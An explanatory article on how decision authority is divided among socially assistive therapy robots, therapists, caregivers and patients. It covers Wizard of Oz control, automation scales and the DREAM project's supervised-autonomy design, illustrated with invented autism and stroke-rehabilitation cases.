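# Who decides when a socially assistive robot helps give therapy: authority, trust and deferral between robot, therapist and caregiver

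## Socially assistive robots and the decisions made in a therapy session

A socially assistive robot helps a person through social interaction, such as talking, demonstrating and encouraging, rather than by moving their body. In therapy, it may lead a child through a game to practise taking turns, or count a stroke patient's arm lifts and praise the last one. Researchers began trying robots with autistic children in the late 1990s, and work with stroke and heart patients followed within a decade. A human, usually a therapist, stays responsible for the treatment, so every session raises the question of which choices the robot may make and which belong to someone else.

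*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) defined the field as the overlap of two older ones. Assistive robotics covers any robot that gives aid or support, including powered wheelchairs. Socially interactive robotics covers robots whose main task is interaction. A socially assistive robot interacts in order to assist, and its conversation succeeds only if it brings measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. The paper's main example was constraint-induced therapy after a stroke, in which a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened arm without needing to touch it. A robot that can watch and talk could do part of that coaching. It would also pose far less physical risk than a machine that grips the patient, which makes it easier to test.

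Robots that physically hold the patient's arm are a separate line of work. MIT News' *Personalized physical therapy* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that supports a stroke patient's arm and adjusts its help to what the patient can do. Johannes Lachner, now at Purdue University, and Noah Geiger developed it at MIT. The first training data came from healthy volunteers who deliberately varied their effort. Therapists in Munich have since begun wearing force-sensing gloves while they treat patients, so that later versions can learn an individual therapist's touch. The robot's moment-to-moment choices are mechanical. *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Geiger, Asfour and colleagues, 2025) presents a control method in which software measures the contact forces and adjusts the robot arm's stiffness and damping to suit. A socially assistive robot's software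 has less definite choices to make: whether to speak, what to ask for, and whether the patient's last attempt deserves praise.

### The robots and the two kinds of therapy

NAO is the most commonly used robot. It is a humanoid 58 centimetres tall, with 25 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) and sensors for sight, sound and touch. *A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism* (Alabdulkareem, Alhakbani and Al-Nafjan, 2022) found it in eight of the experiments reviewed, more than any other model. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a systematic review of 70 studies, Pepper, a taller humanoid on wheels, was the second most common named robot after NAO.

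Kaspar is rarer, but its makers at the University of Hertfordshire have described it in unusual detail. According to *Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019), the first version, from 2005, had the body of a shop-window dummy of a two-year-old and a face with simplified human features. Later versions have touch sensors and a torso that turns, so the robot can turn away when a child hits it. The team used this to teach children which kinds of touch are acceptable.

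Kaspar is used mainly to give autistic children practice in social skills. Robots have most often been used to teach imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person and sharing that attention). Therapists commonly teach such skills in short structured trials, in which the child gets a cue and time to respond, then praise, a hint or another try. In one of Kaspar's games, the child brings a toy animal into the robot's view and the robot reacts once the toy is visible, which gives the child practice in working out what someone else can see.

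The other kind of therapy is exercise coaching, where patients struggle less to understand the task than to keep doing it. Feil-Seifer and Matarić's laboratory worked with stroke patients and with heart-surgery patients who had to do breathing exercises. They also pointed to cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain injury, because it too calls for repetitive exercise and caregivers struggle to get children to comply. *Analysis of the therapeutic interaction provided by a humanoid robot* (Platz, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) compared the conduct of a humanoid robot, which led 17 stroke survivors through arm training over nine sessions, with that of human therapists treating 21 others. Trials in this area are small. One listed in *Sensor-Based Hand and Upper-Limb Movement Intention Recognition in Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* randomised stroke patients to a socially assistive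 robot, a computer or usual care. It enrolled 33 people, of whom 26 finished.

### Who takes part

Besides the patient and the therapist, there is often a caregiver, such as a parent in the room or a spouse at home. Research sessions tend to add an operator, who controls some or all of what the robot does, and a developer, who wrote the software and so determined in advance what the robot can do. One person may have several of these roles. The supervisor is the person responsible for the robot's conduct in a session. This is usually the therapist, and at home often the caregiver, but need not be the operator.

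Feil-Seifer and Matarić wrote of a robot "serving many masters" whose needs could conflict. They wanted the people already giving care to be able to start, stop and configure the robot without an expert. Practice has lagged behind this goal. In 22 of the 70 studies covered in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a human controlled at least part of the robot. The operator was a researcher in nine of these studies and a working professional, such as a therapist or a hotel employee, in only five. In the other eight, users operated the robot themselves, often because steering it was part of the exercise.

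### Wizard of Oz control and its price

In Wizard of Oz control, a hidden person operates the robot remotely, so that the patient thinks the robot is acting by itself. The name comes from the children's story in which the wizard turns out to be a man working machinery behind a screen.

Research began with people operating the robots because a person can read a child's mood and choose a fitting response, which early software could not do, and because a team can try out a therapy before anyone has built the software to run it. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* gives the example of Probo, a soft robot that looks like a stuffed elephant, whose operator could adapt at once when a child reacted unexpectedly. *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism* (Huijnen, Lexis and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the journal literature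 and found 19 studies that used Wizard of Oz control, ten that used autonomous robots and three that used something in between. Operators have also controlled robots in exercise programmes. In *Effect of Robotic Delivery of Physical Activity and Fall Prevention Exercise*, the robot Pepper kept older adults company on a 15-minute walk while operators in another room, one of them wearing a virtual-reality headset, supplied its gestures and conversation.

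On the first Kaspar robot, a human operator had to trigger every behaviour. The operator, who might be a researcher, therapist, teacher or parent, had to watch the child and control the robot at the same time, and make sure that each response still fitted what the child was doing. Wood and colleagues call the workload "very high" and the method unsustainable for long-term use. Their later games about what the robot can see added to the workload, because the right response depends on where a toy is or which side of a cube is facing Kaspar.

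The team had already tried full autonomy and been disappointed. The second Kaspar played a collaborative game without an operator, tracking the children's movements through game controllers strapped to their arms. Pairs of children collaborated better afterwards, but nobody could adjust the game during play. That ruled out the children with the greatest support needs, who had taken part in most of the earlier work. The straps could also distract the children or make them uncomfortable. The team turned to partial automation, and in the 2019 version the software proposes an action and the operator approves or overrides it. This is close to what researchers call supervised autonomy.

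In two projects with dementia patients, technical specialists operated the robot, at least at first. In the group therapy described in *What helps, what hinders?*, staff from an artificial intelligence department ran it from outside the room. When the therapists took over with a tablet, they were too absorbed in the controls to give the patients enough attention. In *Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment*, the operator was the developer who had written the control software, and the researchers expected that anyone else would need extensive training. A clinic that copies the method therefore needs either a second skilled person in every session or a therapist who divides their attention between the robot and the patient.

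The method also raises an objection on principle, because it deceives the patient and requires the operator to take part. Some critics add that such an experiment studies two people communicating through a puppet, and so reveals little about how people get on with robots.

*Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) argues that Wizard of Oz control is unsustainable, but that full autonomy is unrealistic and undesirable. Its reason is that in some therapies every action has to suit the treatment goals, the situation and the patient's state, and no robot's choices would be that good.

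### How therapy robots are controlled now

Most therapy robots still depend heavily on a human. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies from the previous ten years. It counted ten in which therapists led the sessions, nine that were mixed, and two that were fully autonomous or did not specify. (These add up to 21, so one study probably appears twice.) In the therapist-led studies, the robot followed a fixed script or a human's direct commands. In the mixed studies, the therapist set the goals and parameters, and the robot then guided the exercises, gave feedback or supported practice at home. In NAOTherapist, for example, a system built on the NAO robot, clinicians adapt the plan to the child and the robot runs the exercises. Because the review excluded purely physical rehabilitation,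 it is a better guide to speech, play and attention than to exercise coaching, though several of its studies combined the two.

Most robot therapies that support the mental health of neurodivergent children still rely on Wizard of Oz control, according to *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025).

*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* seems to contradict this, since it classes 68.6 percent of its studies as fully autonomous. Part of the gap comes from the sample: the search terms favoured automated systems, the studies include robot waiters and shop assistants, and only 5.7 percent took place in clinical settings. The rest comes from the review's definition, which counts a robot as fully autonomous if it carries out every action itself, even when a human has given it the task. A robot that runs a therapist's exercise plan could therefore be "mixed"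 in one review and "fully autonomous" in the other. It is more useful to ask who makes each decision than to give the whole robot a single label.

### Two cases, and the choices in them

This section uses two invented cases. In the first, a five-year-old autistic girl sits across a low table from a small humanoid robot, and they take turns hitting a drum. She is learning to wait her turn. Her therapist sits beside her with a tablet that shows what the robot is doing, and her father watches from the corner.

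In the second case, a 68-year-old man is back home after a stroke that weakened his right arm. A robot on the kitchen table demonstrates a movement, tracks his attempts with a camera, counts them and comments on them. His physiotherapist wrote the exercise programme and sees him once a week. On the other days his wife supervises, starting the session and staying within earshot.

| Choice | Turn-taking game | Arm exercises | How often it comes up |
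|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of treatment | Waiting for a partner's turn without a reminder | Lifting a cup to a shelf | Every few weeks or months |
| Activity | Drum, ball or building blocks | Which exercises to do today | Each session |
| Difficulty | How long the robot's turn lasts | Height of the target, number of repetitions | Every few minutes |
| Amount of help | Wait, point, or say whose turn it is | Wait, remind, or demonstrate again | Each attempt |
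| Verdict on the attempt | Does a hand that starts towards the drum and stops count as waiting? | Did the arm do the work, or did he lean? | Each attempt |
| Next sentence | Praise, a correction, a joke | Praise, a correction, a question about pain | Every few seconds |
| Carry on, pause or stop | She covers her ears | He rubs his shoulder | At any moment |

Professionals are most protective of their judgement over the decisions in the first row. The 53 autism specialists whom Huijnen and colleagues brought together named 74 objectives, and described fitting these to the particular child at the particular time as a crucial part of their work. They warned that what suits one child perfectly may give another a panic attack.

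Occupational therapists have a fine scale for the amount of help they give. Jason Wilson and Linda Tickle-Degnen, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, cite an assessment manual with nine levels of assistance, from verbal support to complete assistance. A patient who gets too much help comes to depend on it, while one who gets too little may not know what to do next and may lose the desire to try. A robot coach that only talks and demonstrates cannot provide the highest levels of assistance, but it has to choose the right lower level repeatedly within half an hour.

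Decisions lower in the table have to be made much faster. The physiotherapist can think about a goal for a week, but the robot's next sentence has to come within a second or two or the exchange stalls. A human who had to supply or approve every sentence would be back in the position of Kaspar's first operators. The quick decisions are often harmless, but not always, so speed alone can't determine which ones to leave to the robot. Suppose the man winces on his eighth lift and the robot, which has registered only a complete movement, says "two more". The robot has then decided whether he exercises through a pain that his physiotherapist would have wanted to ask about.

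## Decision authority and how it can be divided

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a given choice in therapy, whoever or whatever carries it out. When a robot tells a patient exercising at home to do two more lifts, the physiotherapist may have set that number a week ago, the software may have calculated it from the last eight lifts, or the patient may have asked for it. The instruction sounds the same in each case, but who may change the number depends on who had the right to set it.

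Authority is easy to confuse with control, autonomy and responsibility. Control means making the robot move or speak. Autonomy is what the robot can do unaided. Responsibility means having to answer for the result.

All four can differ in an ordinary week of arm exercises. Suppose the physiotherapist's plan lists eight exercises, each with a maximum number of repetitions, and only the physiotherapist may change the plan. Every morning the robot picks four of the eight, based on how the previous day went. On Thursday its software picks the cup lift without human intervention, so the robot controls that choice. It also has the autonomy to choose. It might well be able to make up a ninth exercise too, but it has no authority to do so. The physiotherapist keeps authority over the list and has delegated only the choice among the eight to the robot. If the cup lift injures the man's shoulder, the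 robot can't answer for it, so that falls to the physiotherapist, the clinic and perhaps the manufacturer.

Authority and control can also be separated in other ways. In a Wizard of Oz session, a researcher at a laptop may control every word the robot speaks while the therapist in the room has the authority to redirect or end the session. The stroke patient's wife has the authority to stop the exercises, but if she is in the garden when he winces, she has no control over what happens next.

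"Autonomy" also has two meanings. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The exercise robot is highly self-sufficient but barely self-directed. Published labels usually refer to self-sufficiency. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* applies the label "fully autonomous" regardless of who set the task, and includes robots whose operator can take over a function but doesn't have to. Readers therefore can't tell from the label who has the right to overrule the robot.

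### What the classic scales measure

Engineers have tried to put the division of work between people and machines on a scale since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale is usually shortened as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts |
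| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to object, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

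This scale comes closest of the classic ones to measuring authority. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for therapy. If the therapist doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Above level 6, the human has no say before the action, and these levels differ mainly in how much the human learns about it.

The scale describes a single decision, but a machine also does other work before and after it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work.

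In the arm exercises, acquiring information means tracking the elbow with a camera. Analysis means working out whether the man lifted with his arm alone or leaned back to help it. The decision is whether to praise him, correct him or ask about pain, and carrying it out means speaking the sentence. A designer could fully automate the tracking and the speaking while leaving the judgement about leaning to a human. That robot would have no single level of automation, since it might be at level 10 for tracking and level 2 for analysis.

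Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted this thinking to robots in 2014. They defined a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a goal within its task without outside control. Their framework also has ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy, and specifies whether the human, the robot or both sense, plan and act at each level. Supervisory control is near the top: the robot does all three while a human monitors it and can override it or set a new goal. The framework's guidance for choosing a level starts with what the task is and what could go wrong. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* reports that an earlier review found a mismatch between the autonomy of published robots and what the framework would recommend, and that researchers rarely explained their choice.

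The framework mostly measures self-sufficiency, or how much the robot does unaided. Two exercise robots could be equally able to sense, plan and act alone but have different permissions. One might be allowed to change a patient's exercises whenever its software predicts a benefit, while the other might only be allowed to reorder a list.

Some researchers no longer try to rank autonomy on a single scale. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) distinguishes six forms of autonomy, grouped by whether they concern human involvement while the robot is running, human involvement beforehand, or how a running robot expresses autonomy. A more basic concern is that single-scale models may not describe how operators behave in complex automated systems, a point on which Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the engineer David Kaber in a reply to him. For example,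 a therapist with the formal power to veto might approve everything in one session and take over completely in the next, but the design documents would list both sessions as level 6.

### Who decides what in the two cases

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: the robot's own abilities, the advice its software can give, how much of the work can run without a human stepping in, and which people choose the goals, approve risky actions, can overrule the machine and answer for the outcome. The scales tend to leave out the last of these, which has to be specified for each decision. The table gives a plausible division for the two invented cases, though other therapists could reasonably choose a different one.

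| Decision | Turn-taking game | Arm exercises at home |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The therapist, in agreement with the girl's parents | The patient and the physiotherapist together |
| Plan | The therapist, who also lists what the robot must never do with this girl | The physiotherapist alone |
| Activity | The therapist picks the drum; the girl may refuse it | The robot picks from the plan; the patient may swap |
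| Difficulty | The robot proposes a longer turn; the therapist has to approve it | The robot, within limits the physiotherapist has set |
| Next action | The robot, unless the therapist objects in time | The robot; the physiotherapist sees the record at the weekly visit |
| Stopping | The girl, her father, the therapist or the robot | The patient, his wife or the robot |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the turn-taking game is at level 1 for the goal, level 5 for difficulty and level 6 for the next action. The home exercises are also at level 1 for the goal, but at level 7 or 8 for the next action. The home-exercise robot is therefore "more autonomous" in what it says, but not in deciding the treatment, since neither robot may change the goal.

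The table includes patients because they make decisions too. In their paper on dignity in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, Jason Wilson and Linda Tickle-Degnen argue that people who are capable of it should use their own judgement about how to follow a care plan. The robot or human assisting them should respect their choices while guiding them towards the essential parts of the treatment. A man of 68 has the right to do his exercises after lunch, or to skip one he finds humiliating. The five-year-old has less say over her treatment, but she can refuse the drum, and a robot that kept pressing her to play would be failing at therapy even if it was following its script.

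Stopping differs from the other rows because several people can safely have the right to do it, and any one of them can use it without asking the rest. Two people with equal authority over the goal, by contrast, might disagree and get stuck. An unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes of practice. Restarting is riskier, so fewer people should be allowed to do it. If the man stops because his shoulder hurts, his wife might be allowed to resume the other exercises, but the cup lift should wait for the physiotherapist.

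### Four forms of human authority

The table also mixes different ways for a human to have the final say: approving an action beforehand, vetoing it, remaining on call, or reviewing it afterwards. Each requires a different amount of attention and fails in a different way.

Engineers call it management by consent when the robot must get a supervisor's approval before acting. This suits infrequent decisions that can be delayed, such as whether to make the girl wait ten seconds instead of five. If the therapist is busy soothing her, the robot sits idle, which is awkward but rarely harmful.

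Under a veto, also called passive acceptance, the robot announces its choice and goes ahead unless the supervisor objects within a set time. This keeps the game moving, but silence can mean either that the therapist agreed with the choice or that they were looking at the child and never saw it, and the software treats both cases the same. The length of the window also matters, since half a second gives the supervisor almost no chance to object.

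A supervisor who is on call doesn't see each action in advance. The robot carries on, and the human steps in when it asks for help or when something looks wrong. The wife has this role, which frees her to do other things but relies on somebody noticing the problem. If the camera registers a complete lift but misses the wince, the robot won't call her, and the patient has to speak up himself.

Reviewing afterwards means reading the record and changing what happens next time. The physiotherapist can't undo a painful ninth lift on Tuesday but can lower the limit before the following week. The review's usefulness depends on what was recorded. If the log contained only completed repetitions, the session would look successful. If it also included the man's ratings of effort and pain, the physiotherapist might see why he gave up on Friday.

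Caregivers can have more than one of these forms of authority during the same activity. In a design for people with intellectual disabilities that Jainendra Shukla and colleagues present in the workshop proceedings, the caregiver selects the activity, and software estimates the participant's emotional state and engagement. The robot then plans whether to continue, encourage the participant or stop, and carries out its plan in agreement with the caregiver. The description leaves open whether agreement means an explicit yes or only no objection. That would be one of the main things for a clinic installing the system to settle.

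### The argument for authority over every action

The best-known argument for close supervision comes from DREAM, a European project whose robot proposes actions that a therapist can override. Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children*, rejected full autonomy, by which they meant a robot that can adapt to any event in a session. Their argument takes only a few lines. Written out with the assumption it needs to work, it has three premises:

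1. Every action the robot carries out in therapy should suit the treatment goals, the situation and the child's state.
2. No robot's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, will be perfect, so some of its choices will be unsuitable.
3. A therapist who sees a proposed action can recognise an unsuitable one in time to stop it.

Therefore the therapist must be able to override every action before the robot carries it out. The first two premises are in the paper, and the third is implicit. A veto would satisfy this conclusion, since it does not require the therapist to approve each action.

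The first premise is doubtful because many actions are trivial. In the project's own design, the robot blinks in a humanlike rhythm and turns its gaze towards sounds. A therapist would probably gain little from inspecting a blink. Other actions are too urgent. If the robot loses its balance, it interrupts everything else and tries to limit the damage from the fall. No human could approve that in time, and waiting for permission would make the robot more dangerous to a child sitting in front of it.

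No robot behaviour is trivial for every child. One autistic child may enjoy a sudden turn of the robot's head, while another may find it frightening. Because the therapist knows about such a sensitivity before the session, they can forbid the movement in advance, which is easier than catching each sudden head turn. The system of Esteban and colleagues allows this by letting the therapist set the script and rule out behaviours for a particular child. The proceedings of the workshop held the following year also narrowed the premise from "a therapeutic scenario" in general, as the 2017 paper had put it, to "certain therapeutic scenarios", which leaves room for therapies in which an ill-chosen remark does no harm.

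The second premise, that the robot is imperfect, is true, but it doesn't show that a supervisor must be able to override everything the robot does. Human therapists are imperfect too, and nobody concludes that a colleague must be able to override each of their sentences. Supervision is worthwhile if the robot and the supervisor together choose better than the robot alone, and by enough to justify the supervisor's effort. This varies with the decision, since software may count lifts more reliably than a tired spouse but be worse at telling fatigue from boredom.

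The strongest argument for the therapist's authority is that therapists know things about a patient that they may be unable to specify for a robot. Rehabilitation therapists told Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018), in *Social Robots for Engagement in Rehabilitative Therapies*, that they get "a feel" for a patient, usually in the first conversation, and that it shapes how they work with that person. All of them found this hard to put into words. If they can't state it, they can't write it into a plan or a list of forbidden behaviours, so it can enter the session only through someone who is watching. This justifies an override better than the robot's imperfection does, because it explains why the human's judgement should prevail when the two disagree, at least about motivation and mood.

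Improvements in software may change how authority can be divided. The DREAM design predates large language models, which now let robots hold unscripted conversations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use such models. They found that the robots' autonomy varied widely, and described the research as largely exploratory. Better conversation weakens the claim that autonomy is unrealistic. It also makes advance approval harder, because a therapist can read 40 prepared sentences before a session but not the sentences that a language model has yet to produce.

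The third premise is the weakest, because attention is limited. A robot that speaks or gestures every five seconds acts 360 times in half an hour. If the therapist has two seconds to veto each action before it happens, the child spends up to 12 minutes of the session waiting, unless the robot can fit these windows into natural pauses. If one action in a hundred is unsuitable, the therapist has to catch three or four of them while also watching the child. People are bad at this kind of task and tend towards automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it or missing what it doesn't flag. Equipment problems can shorten the veto window further. Esteban and colleagues list slow robot reactions and lost connections to the therapist's computer among the problems of their first clinical phase.

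At home the premise usually fails, because the physiotherapist isn't there and the wife has no training in recognising harmful movements. She could have a tablet with an override button, but she would then have to sit beside her husband for every session, so the robot would save her no time. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026) describes the same trade-off in workplaces, where a person has to attend to a remotely operated robot throughout the task but gives a more autonomous one orders only at intervals.

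A power to override the robot seems worth having even if the supervisor seldom uses it, because a stop button has few drawbacks and one use may prevent a child's panic attack. Part of the conclusion therefore still holds. But the supervisor can interrupt the robot during an action as well as before it, so this benefit doesn't require the robot to pause for inspection before every action. Giving someone a power they can't realistically use can also harm them, since others may later blame them for what the robot did.

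A veto over individual actions is therefore justified where an unsuitable action could do real harm, a supervisor is present who can judge better than the software, and there is time to object. With the therapist beside the five-year-old, those conditions hold for a longer turn or a change of activity, and perhaps for a correction after the child has grabbed the drumstick. For blinks and routine praise, authority over the script is enough. In the kitchen, human authority has to come mostly from the limits in the plan, the right to stop and the weekly review.

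### What therapists, parents and others say they want

The DREAM project also surveyed 416 people about what they would accept, and Esteban and colleagues report the main answers. Asked whether it is ethically acceptable to use social robots in therapy for autistic children, 48 percent agreed and 37 percent strongly agreed. Support was much lower for robots that replace therapists in teaching skills, with 18 percent agreeing and 8 percent strongly agreeing. The project took its survey research as a strong indication that full robot autonomy is undesirable with vulnerable children.

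That interpretation goes further than the answers support. A robot can run a game without anyone approving its moves and still not replace the therapist, who chose the game and is sitting beside the child. Someone who objects to replacing the therapist might accept that arrangement or might want a veto over every sentence the robot says, and the two questions don't distinguish between these views. The sample is another limitation. Parents of autistic children made up 22 percent and therapists or teachers of such children 16 percent, together about 67 people. Most of the others were psychology students or people involved in organisations. In the project's survey work, men, younger adults and people with experience of robots tended to be more accepting.

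Interviews address the division of authority more directly. Winkle and colleagues spoke to 21 therapists in Bristol, including physiotherapists, occupational therapists, speech therapists and sports rehabilitation therapists. Twenty took part in focus groups, and eight gave individual interviews. Halfway through each focus group, the researchers demonstrated the robot Pepper leading wrist exercises for arthritis and guiding someone through preparing a microwave meal. Before the demonstration, many participants struggled to see what such a robot would offer beyond a phone app or a fitness tracker. Their comments were markedly more positive afterwards, though they had only watched a researcher play the patient and hadn't used a robot in their own practice.

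For adult patients, these therapists mainly wanted help between appointments. All of them prescribed exercises for patients to do alone, which patients often don't do. The researchers concluded that the robot should guide patients through what the therapist has prescribed, remind them at agreed times, record what they do and provide a link back to the therapist. In the terms used here, the therapist keeps authority over the plan and reviews the results, while the robot takes on much of the next action. The therapists thought patients would find a robot harder to ignore than a screen. They disagreed about whether being watched by a robot could make patients feel accountable the way seeing a therapist does.

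They were most cautious about technique. They liked the idea of the robot demonstrating exercises but doubted it could do so accurately, and suggested using a tablet or another conventional method instead. They were also wary of letting it evaluate how well a patient performed a movement. An occupational therapist asked how a robot could observe a person and know what to do without being told, since therapists often act on what they see before the patient says anything.

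The therapists would let the robot praise patients but not judge their attempts, although both happen at every repetition. This goes against the assumption that a robot should take over the frequent decisions and leave the rare ones to people. The therapists suggested that the robot could instead ask patients to rate their own performance, which doesn't require a therapist in the room. Therapists already ask patients to do this so that they learn to recognise a good movement for themselves.

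Therapists, patients and relatives could also share control over the robot's manner. Winkle and colleagues proposed a simple interface where therapists, patients and, where appropriate, relatives enter facts about the patient, such as previous activity, work and family support. These facts would determine how direct the robot is, how it gives feedback and how often it accepts a refusal to exercise. Seven of the eight interviewees had resisted sorting patients into fixed types but could readily name the traits that guided their own approach. The interface would let its users influence thousands of small decisions without approving each one, but somebody would still have to decide whose entry counts when, for example, a patient describes himself as highly motivated and his wife disagrees.

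Workers in other fields also want to limit what robots decide. The participants in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* were discussing workplaces, where an irritating robot mostly bothers colleagues, so their preference is weak evidence about therapy. But it suggests that people who treat children or stroke patients aren't the only ones reluctant to hand over decisions.

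## Supervised autonomy, in which the robot proposes and the therapist can override

The DREAM project argued that a therapist must be able to override every action, and it built a robot that works in roughly this way. Under this arrangement, which the project's partners called supervised autonomy, the therapist, as supervisor, gives the robot goals and can override the actions it chooses to reach them. Young autistic children practised imitation, joint attention and turn-taking with the robot, a NAO. The project ran from 2014 to 2019 with European Commission funding, and its partners included psychologists at Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, and engineers in Belgium, Britain, Sweden and France.

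### How the software arrives at a proposal

The child sits at a small table about 30 centimetres from the robot. Three colour cameras and two Kinect depth sensors cover the scene. Software uses their images to find the child's face, estimate where the child is looking, follow ten joints of the body and track the toys. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) explains that the child wears no sensors because autistic children are often sensitive to new clothing and equipment. The 2017 version recognised speech only in English, so its speech recognition was of little use in a Romanian clinic.

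Next, classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, turn positions and angles into behaviours that are meaningful to a therapist. DREAM's therapists labelled recordings of earlier sessions, and the classifiers learned which movements went with which label. During a session, they give a probability for every behaviour on the therapists' list. A raised arm might be rated 60 percent likely to be a wave and 30 percent likely to be a reach for a toy. The classifiers can also report that they recognised nothing, so the rest of the software doesn't have to rely on a guess.

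A second stage estimates the child's engagement, motivation and performance from how these probabilities change over time. A child who has looked away for three turns in a row has probably lost interest, whereas a single glance at the window is weak evidence. Esteban and colleagues relied on therapists to define such patterns, and aimed to meet those therapists' requirements rather than develop a general theory of engagement.

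The robot follows a script that therapists compose in a graphical editor. Each step specifies the robot's action and, where needed, the response expected from the child and the time allowed for it. Billing and colleagues describe 12 scripts for the clinic trial, covering different exercises and levels of difficulty. All of them use the short, structured trials common in autism therapy. After three failed attempts, the therapist at the table gives a hint. A child who reaches the top score at one level moves to the next. Therapists therefore exercise much of the authority over a session before it begins, when they write the script.

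The software's deliberative subsystem proposes an action based on the next script step, the estimates about the child and any instruction from the therapist. This action is usually the next script step. In the 2017 design, if the child had lost interest, the subsystem could also leave the script and propose something to regain the child's attention before continuing.

The finished robot had less autonomy than the 2017 design suggests. According to DREAM's *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019), the project's final account of this software, the therapist, not the robot, suggested leaving the script. The project studied ways of regaining a person's attention separately, and its method for learning from therapists' corrections also stayed outside the core system. The robot could follow a script and judge whether the child had responded as expected, but the therapist did any improvising. This was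 probably safer, since a child who has stopped cooperating is the hardest case to script.

### What the therapist sees and can change

The therapist's screen lists the steps of the script on the left and alternative actions on the right. It also shows the software's assessment of the child's behaviour and performance. When the robot proposes an action, the therapist can trigger it at once, replace it with another, or accept it by doing nothing, in which case the robot goes ahead when the veto period ends. Triggering the action early shortens the pauses that the veto period adds to the game.

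An override can correct two kinds of mistake. The software may misinterpret the child's behaviour, for instance by missing a correct imitation, or it may interpret the behaviour correctly but select a poor response. Billing and colleagues say the supervisor in the clinic trial watched the automatic interpretation and adjusted the robot's responses where necessary. Misinterpretations are easier to settle, because anyone who saw the child wave can tell that the software missed it, whereas deciding whether a response is poor requires judging what suits that child on that day.

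In that trial, one therapist supervised the robot from behind the child, and another sat at the side of the table and helped when the child got stuck. The therapist who could override the robot therefore didn't also have to comfort or prompt the child, but each session with the robot required two professionals.

A low-level layer of the software produces the robot's blinks, glances towards sounds and fall reflex without waiting for input from the screen, but Esteban and colleagues restricted this layer during exercises. The script's choice of where the robot looks takes priority over a stray noise, and the therapist can override it. This matters most in joint attention exercises, where the robot's gaze may be the only cue the child gets. If the robot glanced at a slamming door, a child who correctly followed its gaze would fail the exercise. When a child is friendly or hostile towards it,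 the robot responds only with speech and facial expressions, under the therapist's supervision.

The project team also debated whether the child should notice an override. An open correction would show that the robot can make mistakes like anyone else, while a hidden one, perhaps made through code words agreed beforehand, would keep the robot's behaviour consistent in the child's eyes. With DREAM's screen, the therapist corrects an action before the robot performs it, so the child normally sees only the result. Whenever the therapist picks the robot's words, some of the deception in Wizard of Oz control therefore remains.

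### One proposal accepted, one overridden

Suppose the five-year-old girl from the turn-taking case plays her drum game with a robot of this kind. The numbers are invented. The robot plays four beats while she keeps her hands in her lap. The classifiers estimate a 90 percent probability that she is waiting, which is the response the script expects. The screen shows a proposal to praise her and then offer her the drum. The therapist agrees and leaves the tablet alone. After a few seconds the robot says, "You waited! Your turn."

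Two rounds later, her hand shoots out towards the drum, stops in the air and goes back to her lap. The software assigns a 60 percent probability to reaching and 30 percent to waiting, so it counts the attempt as a failure and proposes "Not yet, it's my turn. Let's try again."

The therapist knows that a week ago the girl would have hit the drum. The goal of the treatment is for her to stop herself without a reminder, and she has just done so for the first time. The robot would have corrected her, but the therapist overrides it by tapping the praise button, and the robot praises her instead.

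To override the robot, the therapist had to notice the girl's hand pause for about a second, read the proposal on the tablet, disagree with it and find the right button before time ran out. The therapist could miss the pause while looking at the tablet, or miss the proposal while looking at the girl. A second therapist behind the girl would help, but would have a worse view of her face.

The same process could guide a stroke patient's arm exercises in a clinic. Software would compare the patient's lift with the one in the script and show the proposed prompt, "two more", on the physiotherapist's screen before the robot spoke. A physiotherapist who had seen the patient wince could replace it with a question about pain. At home, with nobody at the screen, the robot would say "two more" once the time to override it ran out. This example is hypothetical, because DREAM tested its robot only with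 autistic children.

### How many unsuitable actions get through

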